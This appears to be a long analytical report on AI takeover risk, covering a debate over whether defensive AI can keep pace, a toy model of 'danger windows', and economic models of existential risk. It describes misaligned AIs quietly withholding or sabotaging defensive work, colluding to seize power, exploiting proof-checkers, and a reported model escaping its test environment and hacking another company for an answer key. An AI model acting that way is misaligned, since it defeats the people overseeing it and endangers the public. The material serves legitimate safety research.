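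In the same discussion, Finnveden suggested extending Buterin's condition to the armed forces. The US government might buy military AI from several companies, so that different systems ran different units. Kokotajlo agreed that the country could build up its forces so that they would survive betrayal by all of OpenBrain's AIs. But he didn't expect it to do so, because that would slow the race against China, officials would already have judged the AIs aligned, and the AIs would be superb lobbyists.

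Buterin argues that the "endgame" in hacking favours defenders. Carefully written software has fewer and fewer bugs per thousand lines, and better isolation limits the damage from those that remain. An attacker with sole access to a superhuman bug-finder would find many, but if everyone has one, developers can find the bugs before releasing the code. He expects flaws to persist where human intentions are hard to specify and in software whose security hardly matters, but not in systems that keep people alive. He adds that if a hundred million superintelligent copies cannot produce secure code, superintelligence may be less powerful than AI 2027 assumes.

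That argument works only if some of those copies are working honestly for the defenders. It also describes the eventual state of security, and the transition to that state may be dangerous. In *The End-State Fallacy*, Lahav (2026) separates the two and argues that AI is currently increasing offensive capability faster than defensive capacity. Project Glasswing's backlog of unfixed flaws fits his view. Buterin remains optimistic. In *Vitalik Buterin Advocates for AI-Powered Verification to Make Crypto Safer*, Inabinet (2026) reports that Buterin expects one of the most important security tools to be AI-assisted formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a program meets its specification.

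Buterin wants to counter persuasion with a less uniform information environment and a personal AI for everyone that runs on the user's own device and is loyal to them. People facing a superhuman persuader would then have the help of an analyst that is only slightly less intelligent. If time is short, he would settle for equipping the politicians, officials and programmers who make the crucial decisions.

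Kokotajlo asked where that analyst would come from. In the race ending, nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. DeepCent's AI might be clever enough, but it is misaligned too, and American leaders would be right not to trust it. His co-author Eli Lifland thought it mattered more whether people could learn by 2028 to tell if an AI is aligned. Having to hide such a method would constrain AIs that are only somewhat superhuman, though superintelligent ones could probably hide it.

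### Would anyone build the defences in time?

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, doubted that society would use AI defensively even when it could. He had not read Buterin's essay, but his comment challenged the hope that defensive AI will stay ahead. Some people had developed delusions in long conversations with chatbots, and he asked where the AI was that could talk them out of it and why nobody had built it beforehand. He added that even disasters do not reliably produce defences, since Covid-19 had not led governments to shut down research that makes viruses more dangerous.

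Project Glasswing is a partial answer, because a developer gave defenders a strong model before general release. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) itself describes the project as an attempt to forestall a cybersecurity crisis. Software companies have obvious reasons to pay for such work, but a person sinking into delusion is unlikely to seek out an AI that disagrees. Yudkowsky's example is therefore better evidence about defences that nobody is eager to buy, which may include protection against persuasion.

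Early effort did not prevent a serious failure that summer. The 80,000 Hours episode *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) describes how an OpenAI model used previously unknown software flaws to escape its test environment, then hacked another company, Hugging Face, in search of an answer key. The model was cheating on a test, which is far from taking over the world, but neither company's defences stopped it.

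### Could an AI withhold defensive work unnoticed?

If the best AIs are all misaligned, people who want better defences will have to ask those AIs to build them. Demski pointed out that the AIs could fail to produce any technology that would block a takeover, or make it badly. Kokotajlo expected them to do the same with the wearable device that Buterin imagines protecting people from new infections.

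The researcher Tom Davidson asked whether an AI could do this without giving itself away. If people caught it deliberately not producing an insight it was capable of, they could train it to stop, which might also remove some of its misalignment. Kokotajlo thought concealment would be easy because Consensus-1 could conspicuously fund defensive projects and leave out only the ones that would stop it. There is no agreed list of what an honest AI should be working on, so the omissions would not prove that it was holding back.

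Davidson then proposed a test in which OpenBrain's staff would ask the AI for the fifty most promising defensive projects and separately ask human experts for their own fifty. An excellent idea that appeared only on the experts' list would be evidence against the AI. He doubted that a company would go to this much trouble and was unsure how much the test would help, but he was still more hopeful than Kokotajlo.

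Kokotajlo replied that OpenBrain's employees would be in the same position with their AI as the public is with OpenAI. Many people, he said, do not want OpenAI's leaders to gain unaccountable power over the world. Outside experts could easily list ten good reforms to prevent it, and quite possibly the company would be carrying out none of them. Yet there is no outcry, because people cannot agree on whether this shows bad intentions or an ordinary difference of opinion.

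Finnveden found the comparison misleading. A few charities may have little influence on OpenAI, he argued, but the US government and most of civil society acting together would have a lot, and a company's power over its own AI is more like theirs. Kokotajlo conceded that the situation would be different if everyone at OpenBrain wanted strong defences and distrusted the AI. He had been imagining leaders who trusted it and a few worried junior employees. They came close to agreeing that the test could help a suspicious company, but differed over whether the company would be suspicious. In the story, OpenBrain has persuaded itself by late 2027 that it has no reason to be.

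Another limit of the test is that it can expose a missing idea only if human experts can think of it, and training might teach the AI to include only the ideas they already have. People can also check some kinds of defensive work much better than others. Anyone with a particle counter can check whether an air filter works, so an AI that sabotaged a million filters would run a high risk of being caught. An adviser meant to detect manipulation is far harder to test, because its users would already need to know who was manipulating them.

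Software with a mathematical proof of its security seems to belong in the same category as the air filters, though Thane Ruthenis, another participant, argued that a superintelligence could exploit errors in the proof-checking program or write a specification that people would misunderstand. That may well be true of an AI far beyond human ability. A weaker AI would have to do this repeatedly without a conspicuous failure, so physical tests and simple, independent proof-checkers should at least raise the level of capability an AI needs to succeed.

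### Is a six-month lead decisive?

Kokotajlo feared that aligned AIs six months behind a misaligned superintelligence would lose, because the superintelligence would think of a strategy they had missed or find a way to sabotage their countermeasures. He would feel better if several American companies were within three months of the frontier and at least one of them had an aligned AI. But he expected the extra work of alignment to set a company back by more than three months.

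Davidson replied that a six-month lag seems tolerable if spreading new physical infrastructure and taking over the world would each take years. If both sides need three years to prepare, a defender who starts six months late still has five-sixths of that time. If the attack needs only a clever idea and a few weeks of preparation, the same delay could leave the defender with nothing ready. *AI 2027* partly supports Davidson, since about two and a half years pass between OpenBrain's fatal misjudgement and the attack. Kokotajlo's best answer is that the AI spends those years removing its rivals, so by 2030 there is no longer a rival six months behind it.

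Davidson thought this made it more valuable for even one laboratory to solve alignment, and gave governments a reason not to merge all development into a single project. Demski agreed that Buterin's picture requires many more independent AI developers than the scenario has. But he doubted that having more developers would be enough, because even a thousand companies would train their AIs with similar methods on similar data, so the AIs might share the same faults.

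Several misaligned AIs might also join forces. Finnveden expected them to overthrow humanity together and divide the spoils. Davidson asked why none of them would side with people instead, when a single informer could expose all the others. Governments could offer rewards through courts and contracts, whereas conspirators planning to break every law have little reason to believe one another's promises. Finnveden liked the idea of offering deals, but he thought people were less than 50% likely to make a credible offer of a large share of future resources, even if it would prevent a takeover. Davidson accepted that superintelligent AIs might become good at bargaining while humans failed to try.

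In 2025, Kokotajlo challenged both Buterin and Davidson to write their own version of the story, predicting that they would struggle to say who builds the defences and when. His own organisation has since written something close to it. AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps the dates of *AI 2027* but gives OpenBrain only a one-month lead over two American competitors, one of which aligns its AI. OpenBrain's misaligned AI escapes and allies itself with DeepCent's, and together they gain influence over weapons in many countries. Even so, the two AIs put their chance of taking over at only 10%, so they settle for a deal that gives them three-quarters of the universe beyond Earth. The aligned AI keeps Earth and the remaining quarter for its human allies.

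The story supports Buterin's point that the outcome depends on who else has strong AI. It cannot show how much the outcome depends on this, because it also makes alignment somewhat easier and the government more competent. In the story, human support gives the aligned AI more computing power, but its opponents can break laws and cause harm freely. According to the commentary, with more time these opponents would have exploited whichever fields favoured attack and eventually won.

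### Common ground, and changes of view in 2026

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree on several points. Buterin wrote that his arguments grow stronger the longer superintelligence takes to arrive, and that its arrival in ten years would be less risky than in three. Kokotajlo agreed that longer timelines leave more room to develop and deploy defences. He also shared Buterin's worry about building a single dominant AI and trusting it to be good. He thought the only one of Buterin's policy proposals he might reject was the preference for "armor the sheep" over "hunt down all the wolves". He argued that societies catch murderers because they cannot put everyone in body armour, and that the most powerful AIs at any time have to be aligned, whatever the defences.

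Plan A, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, turns that common ground into a practical proposal. The project's *AI 2040* presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China agree to slow AI development, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to 80,000 Hours, companies would publish their frontier research, and others in several countries could catch up. Independently trained AIs would monitor one another. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) adds that development would pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human geniuses, because none of the safeguards would contain a true superintelligence.

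Such a world would come much closer to meeting Buterin's conditions than the one in *AI 2027*, and it would include the independent developers that Demski found missing. But Kokotajlo still disagrees with Buterin about the default course. He thinks people will more likely than not lose control of AI under present conditions, and he singles out biological weapons as a field where attack may beat defence. He and his co-authors give Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance of happening, and he puts the risk of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if it does.

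Buterin has also held to his position. In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), he claims only "medium confidence" but opposes what Alexander calls "plan C", in which safety-minded companies would race ahead, use their lead to make their AI safe and release it at the last possible moment. He considers this functionally the same as a nationalist race for dominance, because both concentrate power in people who are sure they are the good guys. EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he argues instead for wider defensive capacity and broader access to openly available models.

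So neither man expects defences to keep up if one developer pulls far ahead, and Kokotajlo thinks there is little time to prevent such a lead. His median date for the full automation of AI research is the end of 2028.

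## Working out when a danger window opens and closes

Buterin and Kokotajlo agree that defences would do better if superintelligence took longer to arrive, but neither calculates how fast the defences would have to improve. A simple model with two curves can give an answer for any assumed speeds. The one below is original to this report and uses invented numbers to show how the dates depend on the assumptions, not to forecast them.

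Let a(t) be the capability of the strongest AI in year t, and let b(t) be the takeover threshold in that year for one chosen chance of success, say 25%. Both are in doublings from the same starting point, so an AI at 3 is eight times as capable as an AI at 0. Assume for now that the strongest AI is misaligned. A danger window is then any time when

a(t) ≥ b(t).

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses similar notation, subtracting society's capacity for control from AI's capability. It warns that the two quantities have no common scale, and that rescaling two unrelated indexes to run from 0 to 1 would not make them comparable. A takeover threshold avoids part of this problem because it is a level of AI capability, though someone still has to estimate it.

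The philosopher Joe Carlsmith similarly describes a developer trying to keep its "capability frontier" within its "safety range", the most powerful AI it can develop and deploy safely. The safety range can grow because the world becomes harder to attack or because developers get better at controlling an AI's motives. Only the first would raise the takeover threshold, b(t), so an AI with trustworthy motives could be above the threshold and still within Carlsmith's safety range.

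### Thresholds that move at a steady rate

Suppose the threshold starts G doublings above the strongest AI. Capability grows by g doublings a year and the threshold by h. After t years, the remaining distance is G + ht − gt, which reaches zero at

t = G / (g − h).

For a fixed threshold, h is zero and the date is G/g. If h is at least as large as g, the distance never shrinks and AI never crosses the threshold.

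If AI starts 10 doublings below a fixed threshold (G = 10) and improves by 4 doublings a year (g = 4), it crosses the threshold after 2.5 years. (For comparison with g, *METR time horizons now 10x year* reports that the length of software task AI can complete grows tenfold a year, or about 3.3 doublings.) If the threshold rises by 2 doublings a year, AI crosses it after 5 years, so defences that improve half as fast as AI double the time available. If careless adoption lowers the threshold by 1 doubling a year, AI crosses it after 2 years.

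The two rates may be linked. If people give AI broader permissions as it becomes more useful, as *The Loss of Control Playbook* predicts, faster progress could both bring AI closer to the threshold and lower it.

*Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (Lohn, 2025) gives some reason to measure defences in doublings. It models a target with several layers of defence, all of which an attack must get through. If each layer fails 43% of the time and every attempt is independent, one more layer multiplies the number of attempts an attacker needs by about 2.3, or about 1.2 doublings. Adding two layers a year would raise the threshold by about 2.4 doublings a year, provided that an AI twice as capable can make only twice as many attempts.

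This result is weaker if attackers learn from their failures. If a layer stays broken once an attacker has found a way through it, each new layer adds a fixed number of attempts instead of multiplying the total. But more attempts also give defenders more chances to notice the attacker. Lohn gives an example with 15 layers, each of which takes 20 attempts on average to break, and a 5% chance of detecting each attempt. If defenders respond to detection by promptly removing the intruder and repairing every broken layer, the chance that even one of 100,000 separate attackers succeeds is less than 5%.

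### When defences start late

Defences may not improve steadily. Suppose the threshold stays at 10 for three years, and then defenders raise it by 6 doublings a year. AI crosses the threshold at year 2.5 and is 2 doublings above it by year 3. The threshold then gains 2 doublings a year on AI and catches up at year 4, so the danger window lasts from year 2.5 to year 4.

If the improvement had begun just before year 2.5, no window would have opened. Each month of delay beyond that point adds three months of danger, one while the threshold stays flat and two while the defenders catch up. If the late effort raised the threshold by 5 doublings a year instead of 6, the threshold would not catch up until year 5, and at 4 doublings a year it would never catch up.

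A sudden jump in capability can reopen the danger window. At year 5, the threshold is at 22 and the strongest AI is at 20, so a jump of 3 doublings takes the AI to 23, above the threshold. If both curves then continue at their earlier rates, the threshold catches up at year 5.5. The same jump at year 6 would not have reopened the window, because the margin would have grown to 4 doublings.

### From windows to total risk

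To turn windows into a total risk, suppose that the hazard rate is 10% a year inside a window and zero outside. If the windows last D years altogether, the chance that a catastrophe happens is

1 − e^(−0.1 × D).

Over the first ten years, the examples give these results:

| Threshold | Danger window | Years of danger | Ten-year risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | From year 2.5 | 7.5 | 53% |
| Rises by 2 a year | From year 5 | 5 | 39% |
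| Falls by 1 a year | From year 2 | 8 | 55% |
| Late defences, no jump | Years 2.5 to 4 | 1.5 | 14% |
| Late defences, jump at year 5 | Years 2.5 to 4 and 5 to 5.5 | 2 | 18% |

The late defences lead to much less total risk than the steady but slower ones, even though AI crosses the threshold two and a half years sooner. They eventually improve faster than AI, so their danger windows close. Over twenty years, the risk stays at 18% with late defences and one jump, but rises to 78% when the threshold gains only 2 doublings a year. Such slow defences delay the crossing, and the total risk depends on whether people use that time to make AI safer or to speed up the defences.

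The small difference between the fixed and falling thresholds is misleading because it results from the flat hazard rate, which makes an AI that has just crossed the threshold as dangerous as one far above it. By year 10, the strongest AI would be 30 doublings above the fixed threshold, or about a billion times as capable as necessary. A 10% hazard rate would be far too low for a misaligned AI with that advantage if it were trying to take over. The model also wrongly counts an AI just below the threshold as harmless.

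### The lag condition

In these examples, the threshold follows its own schedule. But if defenders rely on AI, their defences improve as AI does, after a delay. Let L be the defence lag in years. Suppose the defenders also have a built-in advantage worth k doublings, perhaps because they can inspect their own software and disconnect their own machines. Then

b(t) = a(t − L) + k.

While the defenders are putting one generation of AI to use, the frontier advances by another g × L doublings. Attackers with frontier AI therefore stay ahead when

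g × L > k.

Suppose the lag is six months, the built-in advantage is 3 doublings and AI gains 4 doublings a year. The frontier advances by 2 doublings during the lag, which leaves the defenders 1 doubling ahead. If progress then speeds up to 8 doublings a year, the defenders lose their margin within three months and are 1 doubling behind after six. The danger window has reopened, even though every defence works as well as before and defenders adopt new AI just as promptly. To close it, they would have to cut the lag to less than four and a half months or raise their built-in advantage above 4 doublings.

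Once the new pace is established, the threshold rises exactly as fast as AI capabilities do but stays below them. Matching AI's growth keeps a society safe only if its threshold starts above AI's capabilities and stays there.

In *The Oracle's Gambit*, Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) find a related effect in a simulated contest over software flaws. The attacker must find a flaw and build a way to exploit it, or work backwards from a published fix. The defender must find the flaw, write, test and release a fix, and then wait about 63 days for everyone to install it. When both sides moved from OpenAI's GPT-4o to Anthropic's much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 and the defender's losses hardly changed. Better AI sped up every step except installation, so the attacker could start doing damage earlier, but users still took just as long to install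 the fix.

Giving the newer model only to the defender reduced the frequency to 0.26. These figures are rough because five simulated experts, all running on GPT-5.1, estimated the success rates behind them. But the direction is plausible, and Lohn's model independently supports it. If attack and defence speed up by the same factor, a single attack is no more likely to get through, although attackers have time for more attempts. Even a small change in their relative speed has a much larger effect, and an installation delay that AI cannot shorten causes such a change.

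Landolt and colleagues calculate that, when a developer releases a model like Mythos Preview, the best policy is to give defenders about 168 days of exclusive access. Such a head start means that attackers lag behind the frontier too. If their lag is M years, they stay ahead only when

g × (L − M) > k.

A head start of 168 days would almost cancel a defence lag of six months. Many attackers would lag anyway, according to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), because the developers that spend most on computing reach new capabilities first and smaller ones follow as training gets cheaper.

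Giving defenders a head start with new models would do little against a misaligned frontier AI, because the AI has its own capabilities without any delay and early access would install it in defenders' networks. Policies that protect society from criminals using older models may therefore leave the takeover threshold for the newest model unchanged, or even lower it.

The defence lag also varies between systems. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), frequently updated software such as the Chrome browser gets fixes with little delay, while critical infrastructure is at a clear disadvantage. If the lag were one month for a browser and two years for a power station, AI gaining 4 doublings a year would advance by a third of a doubling during the first lag and by 8 doublings during the second. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) points out that some older systems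 never receive a fix. If those systems depended on updates, no finite advantage would protect them for long.

The built-in advantage may not be constant either. In the model of *The Adversarial Discount* (2026), attackers can degrade defensive AI that is already in use, so they have more to gain from their own investment when defenders have deployed more of it. Defenders who start with an advantage can lose it as they invest. Adding AI would then both shorten the lag and reduce k, and the net effect on safety could be positive or negative.

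### What the model leaves out

One pair of curves cannot represent several routes to takeover. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* distinguishes an AI that gradually gathers power after deployment from one that becomes dangerous inside the laboratory, during or shortly after its development. Suppose the late-defence example describes only cyberattack, and AI could also take over by persuading political leaders. If the threshold for persuasion stayed at 14, AI would cross it at year 3.5. The cyberattack window would still close at year 4, but society would remain in danger from persuasion, and the ten-year risk would return to 53%.

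The curves are also uncertain, and using an average growth rate can produce a badly wrong date. Suppose the threshold is equally likely to rise by 1 or by 5 doublings a year, while AI starts 10 doublings below it and gains 4 a year. If the threshold rises by 1, AI crosses it after about 3.3 years. If it rises by 5, AI never crosses. A forecaster who uses the average, 3, will predict a crossing after 10 years, which is wrong in both cases. Capability growth isn't steady either. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds acceleration on three measures, but these mostly concern programming and mathematics, so the curve for persuasion might be quite different.

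These rates can matter more than the starting lead. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models cyberattack and defence as a race in which both sides keep improving, and argues that the direction of the race matters more than who leads today. In the two-curve model, a society that starts 20 doublings ahead but loses 4 a year has five years before AI crosses the threshold, while one that starts 5 ahead and loses half a doubling a year has ten.

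The 18% risk in the late-defence example applies if the strongest AIs are misaligned throughout. If there were a one-in-five chance of that, and no danger otherwise, the risk would fall to about 4%. The strongest misaligned AI might also be well behind the frontier, which would delay the crossing. EleutherAI's *Dynamical models of AI governability* instead makes the share of uncooperative AI its main variable, and finds that plausible changes in uncertain assumptions can determine whether that share stays small.

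The most basic simplification is to put capability on a single scale. A commenter on Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* considers this reasonable in a toy model, as long as people remember that it is one. Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI has intervals of known size. A general index of benchmark results shows steady progress, while the task lengths measured by the evaluation organisation METR curve sharply upwards. Lewis thinks these are essentially the same progress plotted on different vertical axes. If capability were proportional to task length, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 would exceed all previous progress in AI.

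The crossing date is the same on any scale that ranks AIs in the same order, because an AI above the threshold on one such scale is above it on all of them. But the formula G/(g − h) works only if both curves are straight, and changing the scale can bend them, so using it to extrapolate over many years is unreliable.

The lag condition is easier to rescue, because dividing both sides by g turns it into a comparison of two lengths of time:

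L > k/g.

Here k/g is the time that frontier AI takes to outgrow the defenders' built-in advantage. Researchers could estimate it for cyberattacks without a scale for measuring capability. They could have the newest model attack a practice network defended by progressively older models, and record how old the defending model can be before attacks start to succeed. If attacks succeed once the defending model is eight months old, a hospital that takes a year to adopt new models would be vulnerable.

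## Risk per year and total risk: what formal models say

The two-curve example assumed a hazard rate of 10% a year inside a danger window and zero outside it. In reality the rate would change from year to year, and a policy that lowers it now might raise it later. Economists have a method for adding up such changes, though they developed it for existential risk, meaning human extinction or any equally complete and permanent loss of human welfare, whatever the cause. The economist Philip Trammell and the investor Leopold Aschenbrenner use it to study how the pace of technological progress affects that risk. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025), they conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The paper's 2024 version sets out the basic model in detail.

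### From a hazard curve to a chance of survival

Let δ(t) be the hazard rate in year t. Its graph over time is the hazard curve, and the area under the curve is the cumulative risk. The chance that civilisation survives from now until year T is

S(T) = exp(−∫₀ᵀ δ(t) dt).

If the hazard rate stayed at 0.1% a year, roughly the present figure in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simulation, the area under the hazard curve would be 0.1 after 100 years and the chance of survival would be 90%. The chance would fall to 37% after 1,000 years and to less than 1% after 5,000. Any constant hazard rate above zero makes catastrophe certain eventually. Long-run survival is possible only if the hazard rate falls towards zero fast enough to keep the total area finite.

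### Time spent at each level of technology

In the simplest version of the model, the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. A world where many people can engineer a virus has one hazard rate, and a world that also has fast vaccines has another, whatever the date. If technology keeps advancing, civilisation passes through each level once, so one can add up the risk level by level instead of year by year:

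∫ δ(A(t)) dt = ∫ δ(A) × (1/Ȧ) dA.

Here Ȧ is the speed of progress at level A, so 1/Ȧ is the time spent on each unit of technology. Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level and so halves the cumulative risk.

A society that spends 20 years at an annual hazard rate of 0.1% and then 40 years at 0.5%, after which new technology makes it safe, has a cumulative risk of 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.22 and an 80% chance of survival. If progress were twice as fast, the cumulative risk would be 0.11 and the chance of survival 90%, but the dangerous period would begin in year 10 instead of year 20. Over the first 30 years, the chance of catastrophe would be about 10% in the faster society and 7% in the slower one. The faster society's cumulative risk would remain higher until year 38.

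A reader of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, noticed this effect in its graphs, which covered hundreds of years. Faster growth seemed to raise the risk of extinction over the first hundred years. The reader added that discussions of AI risk usually concern the next 20 to 100 years. Someone who expects AI to determine humanity's future within that time should not count on a benefit that comes later.

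Stopping progress altogether does the most harm in this model, because a society that stays forever at any level of technology with a hazard rate above zero will eventually suffer a catastrophe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returns the world to its state in 1924. The hazard rate may have been much lower then, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and other dangers of the past century again.

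*Strategy* (2026), from the business publication 2PM, argues that pausing "merely increases exposure time" when danger already exists. The model doesn't support that as a general rule. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, catastrophe is certain with or without a temporary pause. And if defences keep improving during a pause in AI development, the level of danger does not stay the same.

### Defences on a fixed schedule

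Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample of their own. Let the hazard rate be A × x, where A is technology that makes the world more dangerous and x represents the danger left over after safety tools and policies have done their work. These improve with the calendar, however fast technology moves:

A = (1 + t)^k and x = (1 + t)^−2.

The number k sets the pace of technology, with k = 0 meaning no progress at all. The unit of time is arbitrary and could be a century. The cumulative risk is

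∫₀^∞ (1 + t)^(k−2) dt = 1/(1 − k)

if k is below 1, and infinite otherwise. With k = 0 the cumulative risk is 1 and the chance of survival is 37%. With k = 0.5 the risk is 2 and the chance of survival 14%. With k at 1 or more, survival is impossible. At exactly 1 the hazard rate still falls all the time, but too slowly. The chance of lasting until time t is 1/(1 + t), which is 10% at t = 9 and 1% at t = 99.

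Faster progress still shortens the time spent at each level, but society now reaches each level with weaker defences. With k = 0.5, A reaches 4 at t = 15, when the hazard rate is 4/256, or 1.6%. With k = 1, A reaches 4 at t = 3, when the hazard rate is 4/16, or 25%. The society with k = 1 passes through that level eight times as quickly but at 16 times the hazard rate, so it takes on twice as much risk there.

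Changing one assumption reverses the result. Suppose defences improve with technology instead of the calendar, so that x = A^−2. The hazard rate is then 1/A, and the chances of long-run survival are:

| Pace of technology (k) | Defences follow the calendar | Defences follow technology |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 14% | 0% |
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 37% |
| 3 | 0% | 61% |

Defences against AI are a mixture of these two kinds, since AI speeds up the search for software flaws but not the installation of fixes. If a share s of the exponent in x comes from technology and the rest from the calendar, faster progress raises the total risk when s is below one half and lowers it when s is above one half. The cutoff of one half is specific to these formulas, but a forecaster judging whether faster AI progress is dangerous still needs to know which defences would speed up with it.

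### Why a richer society might buy more safety

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's main model, neither the calendar nor technology fixes x. An imaginary planner chooses it, weighing present comfort against survival. Here x is the share of possible consumption that society actually enjoys. It gives up the rest by paying for safety or by banning profitable but risky technologies. The hazard rate is

δ = c × A^α × x^β, with β > α > 0 and β > 1.

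The constant c sets the overall scale, α measures how strongly technology raises the hazard rate if policy stays the same, and β measures how strongly sacrifices reduce it. Because β is larger than α, society can always lower the hazard rate by holding consumption steady and devoting all further growth to safety.

While people are poor, they value extra consumption highly, so the planner gives up none of it for safety and the hazard rate rises with technology. As people get richer, extra consumption adds less to their lives and they have a better future to protect, so the planner spends a growing share on safety and the hazard rate falls. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this inverted U an "existential risk Kuznets curve", by analogy with a pattern that economists have proposed for pollution. The hazard rate can fall fast enough for long-run survival only if γ, which measures how quickly extra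 consumption loses its value, is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5.

Their simulation starts in 1949, when nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate is about 0.1% a year today and peaks roughly 25 years from now. The chance of surviving from today onwards is about 65%, and a sudden ten-year leap in technology would add only 0.7 percentage points to it. After the peak, the hazard rate eventually falls each year by

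g × (β − α)(γ − 1)/(β + γ − 1),

where g is the growth rate of technology. With their values (g = 2%, α = 1, β = 2), this comes to 0.4% a year, so the hazard rate takes about 170 years to halve. Wealth that works this slowly would hardly affect a danger window that opens and closes within a decade.

### Thorstad's objection

Both the Kuznets curve and the case for speed depend on risk eventually falling. The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that it will. His paper *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022) examines the view, often attributed to the astronomer Carl Sagan, that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He argues that this "time of perils hypothesis" is probably false, although many people who think existential risk is high need it to be true. If the risk is 20% per century, humanity has a 64% chance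 of surviving two dangerous centuries but only an 11% chance of surviving ten. The risk afterwards must also be very low, or humanity will not stay safe for long.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner agree that people have mostly asserted the hypothesis without defending it well, and they offer the Kuznets curve as an economic reason to believe it. According to *Summary*, an outline of the argument in *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad considered Aschenbrenner's 2020 version the best case for the hypothesis. But that version treated consumption as the source of risk, whereas technological growth plausibly drives the most worrying dangers. Without the link to consumption, the model gives no strong reason to expect those dangers to shrink as people get richer.

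Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply in a footnote that their newer model withstands this criticism. It answers the specific complaint, because technology now raises the hazard rate directly. But the eventual fall in the hazard rate still follows from assuming that β is larger than α and that the planner chooses well. If β were no larger than α, catastrophe would be unavoidable unless consumption fell to zero. No one has measured α or β for AI.

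Real governments may also not behave like the planner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use an estimate by Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley that $400 billion of well-chosen spending over ten years, about 0.06% of the world's consumption, would cut the decade's existential risk by at least a twentieth. If that is roughly right, governments are passing up an extremely cheap way to reduce risk. (The estimate would also put β at 87 or more instead of 2, but the hazard rate in the simulation would still take about 70 years to halve.) Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could overturn their result. The model therefore gives a plausible mechanism by which risk could fall, but Thorstad is right that this is far from showing that risk will fall.

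### Risk from a state and risk from a transition

The risk discussed so far is what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk. It comes from living with technology that already exists, and it builds up for as long as the dangerous state lasts. Transition risk comes from developing something new. The economist Charles Jones compares it to Russian roulette, with each new technology a pull of the trigger. If each technology carries the same risk whenever it is developed, developing them faster does not change the total risk, but stopping early reduces it.

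Experiments may also become more dangerous when people hurry them. Let the transition hazard be proportional to Ȧ^ζ, where Ȧ is the speed of progress. Since faster progress also means less time at each level, the risk from passing through a level is proportional to Ȧ^(ζ−1). Faster progress therefore lowers total risk if ζ is below 1, leaves it unchanged if ζ equals 1 and raises it if ζ is above 1. For example, if laboratories doubled the speed of progress by running twice as many experiments at once, and this quadrupled the yearly risk, ζ would be 2 and total risk would double.

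When a planner can respond to risk by spending on safety, a brief acceleration after that spending has begun lowers total risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the values in the simulation. Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn that their formula exaggerates the benefit, because one safety measure in it protects against many experiments at once. Testing waste water for new diseases does work like that, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment.

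The 2025 version combines the two kinds of risk. In a passage that 2PM quotes, Trammell and Aschenbrenner explain that the safest speed may then be finite, but that it stays above zero if there is any state risk. For example, suppose society has ten units of technology to get through before it is safe. State risk is 1% a year, and transition risk is 0.25% a year multiplied by the square of the speed. At one unit a year, society faces 1.25% risk a year for ten years, a cumulative risk of 0.125. At two units a year, it faces 2% a year for five years, for a total of 0.10. At four, it faces 5% a year for two and a half years, and the total is 0.125 again.

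AI carries both transition risk and state risk. Training a more capable model creates transition risk because the new model may turn out to be hostile. State risk comes from keeping millions of copies of a possibly hostile model at work in the economy. A pause in training stops the transition risk for as long as the pause lasts but does little about the state risk, so the case for pacing AI development depends partly on which risk is larger.

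### What takeover adds

None of these models contains a takeover threshold. Their technology variable covers everything from vaccines to missiles, and their catastrophes include many in which AI plays no part. They also leave out some takeovers, because one that left people comfortable but powerless might not count as a complete loss of welfare. A hazard rate for takeover needs at least two parts:

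takeover hazard = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds.

The takeover threshold affects risk by changing the chance that an attempt succeeds. If misaligned AIs made one attempt every five years on average, each with a 25% chance of success, the hazard rate would be 5% a year and the ten-year risk 39%. If better defences cut the chance of success to 5%, the hazard rate would be 1% a year and the ten-year risk about 10%. This assumes that the number of attempts stays the same when the odds change, which may be wrong for an AI that can wait.

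A burst of progress in AI also differs from the accelerations that Trammell and Aschenbrenner favour. Their result applies when every technology and policy arrives sooner but in the same order. They caution that bringing forward risky inventions without the ones that reduce risk may not lower total risk. If AI improves twice as fast while courts, factories and staff training continue at their usual pace, the calendar column of the table is the better guide.

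### A simulation of cooperative and uncooperative AI

EleutherAI's 2026 simulation, mostly the work of David Johnston, models the willingness of AI systems to work against people. AI systems already help to build their successors, and the simulation divides this labour into a cooperative pool and an uncooperative one, alongside a fixed amount of human labour. Work is uncooperative if a mature later audit would flag it as misbehaviour and it tends to pass the same behaviour on to future systems. The simulation classifies work by task, so a model that misbehaves in 5% of its tasks contributes to both pools.

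Uncooperative work has two sources. People and cooperative AIs produce some by accident, which EleutherAI calls leakage, and uncooperative AIs reproduce their own behaviour. Developers then intercept part of it:

new uncooperative work = (1 − F) × (leakage + self-propagation).

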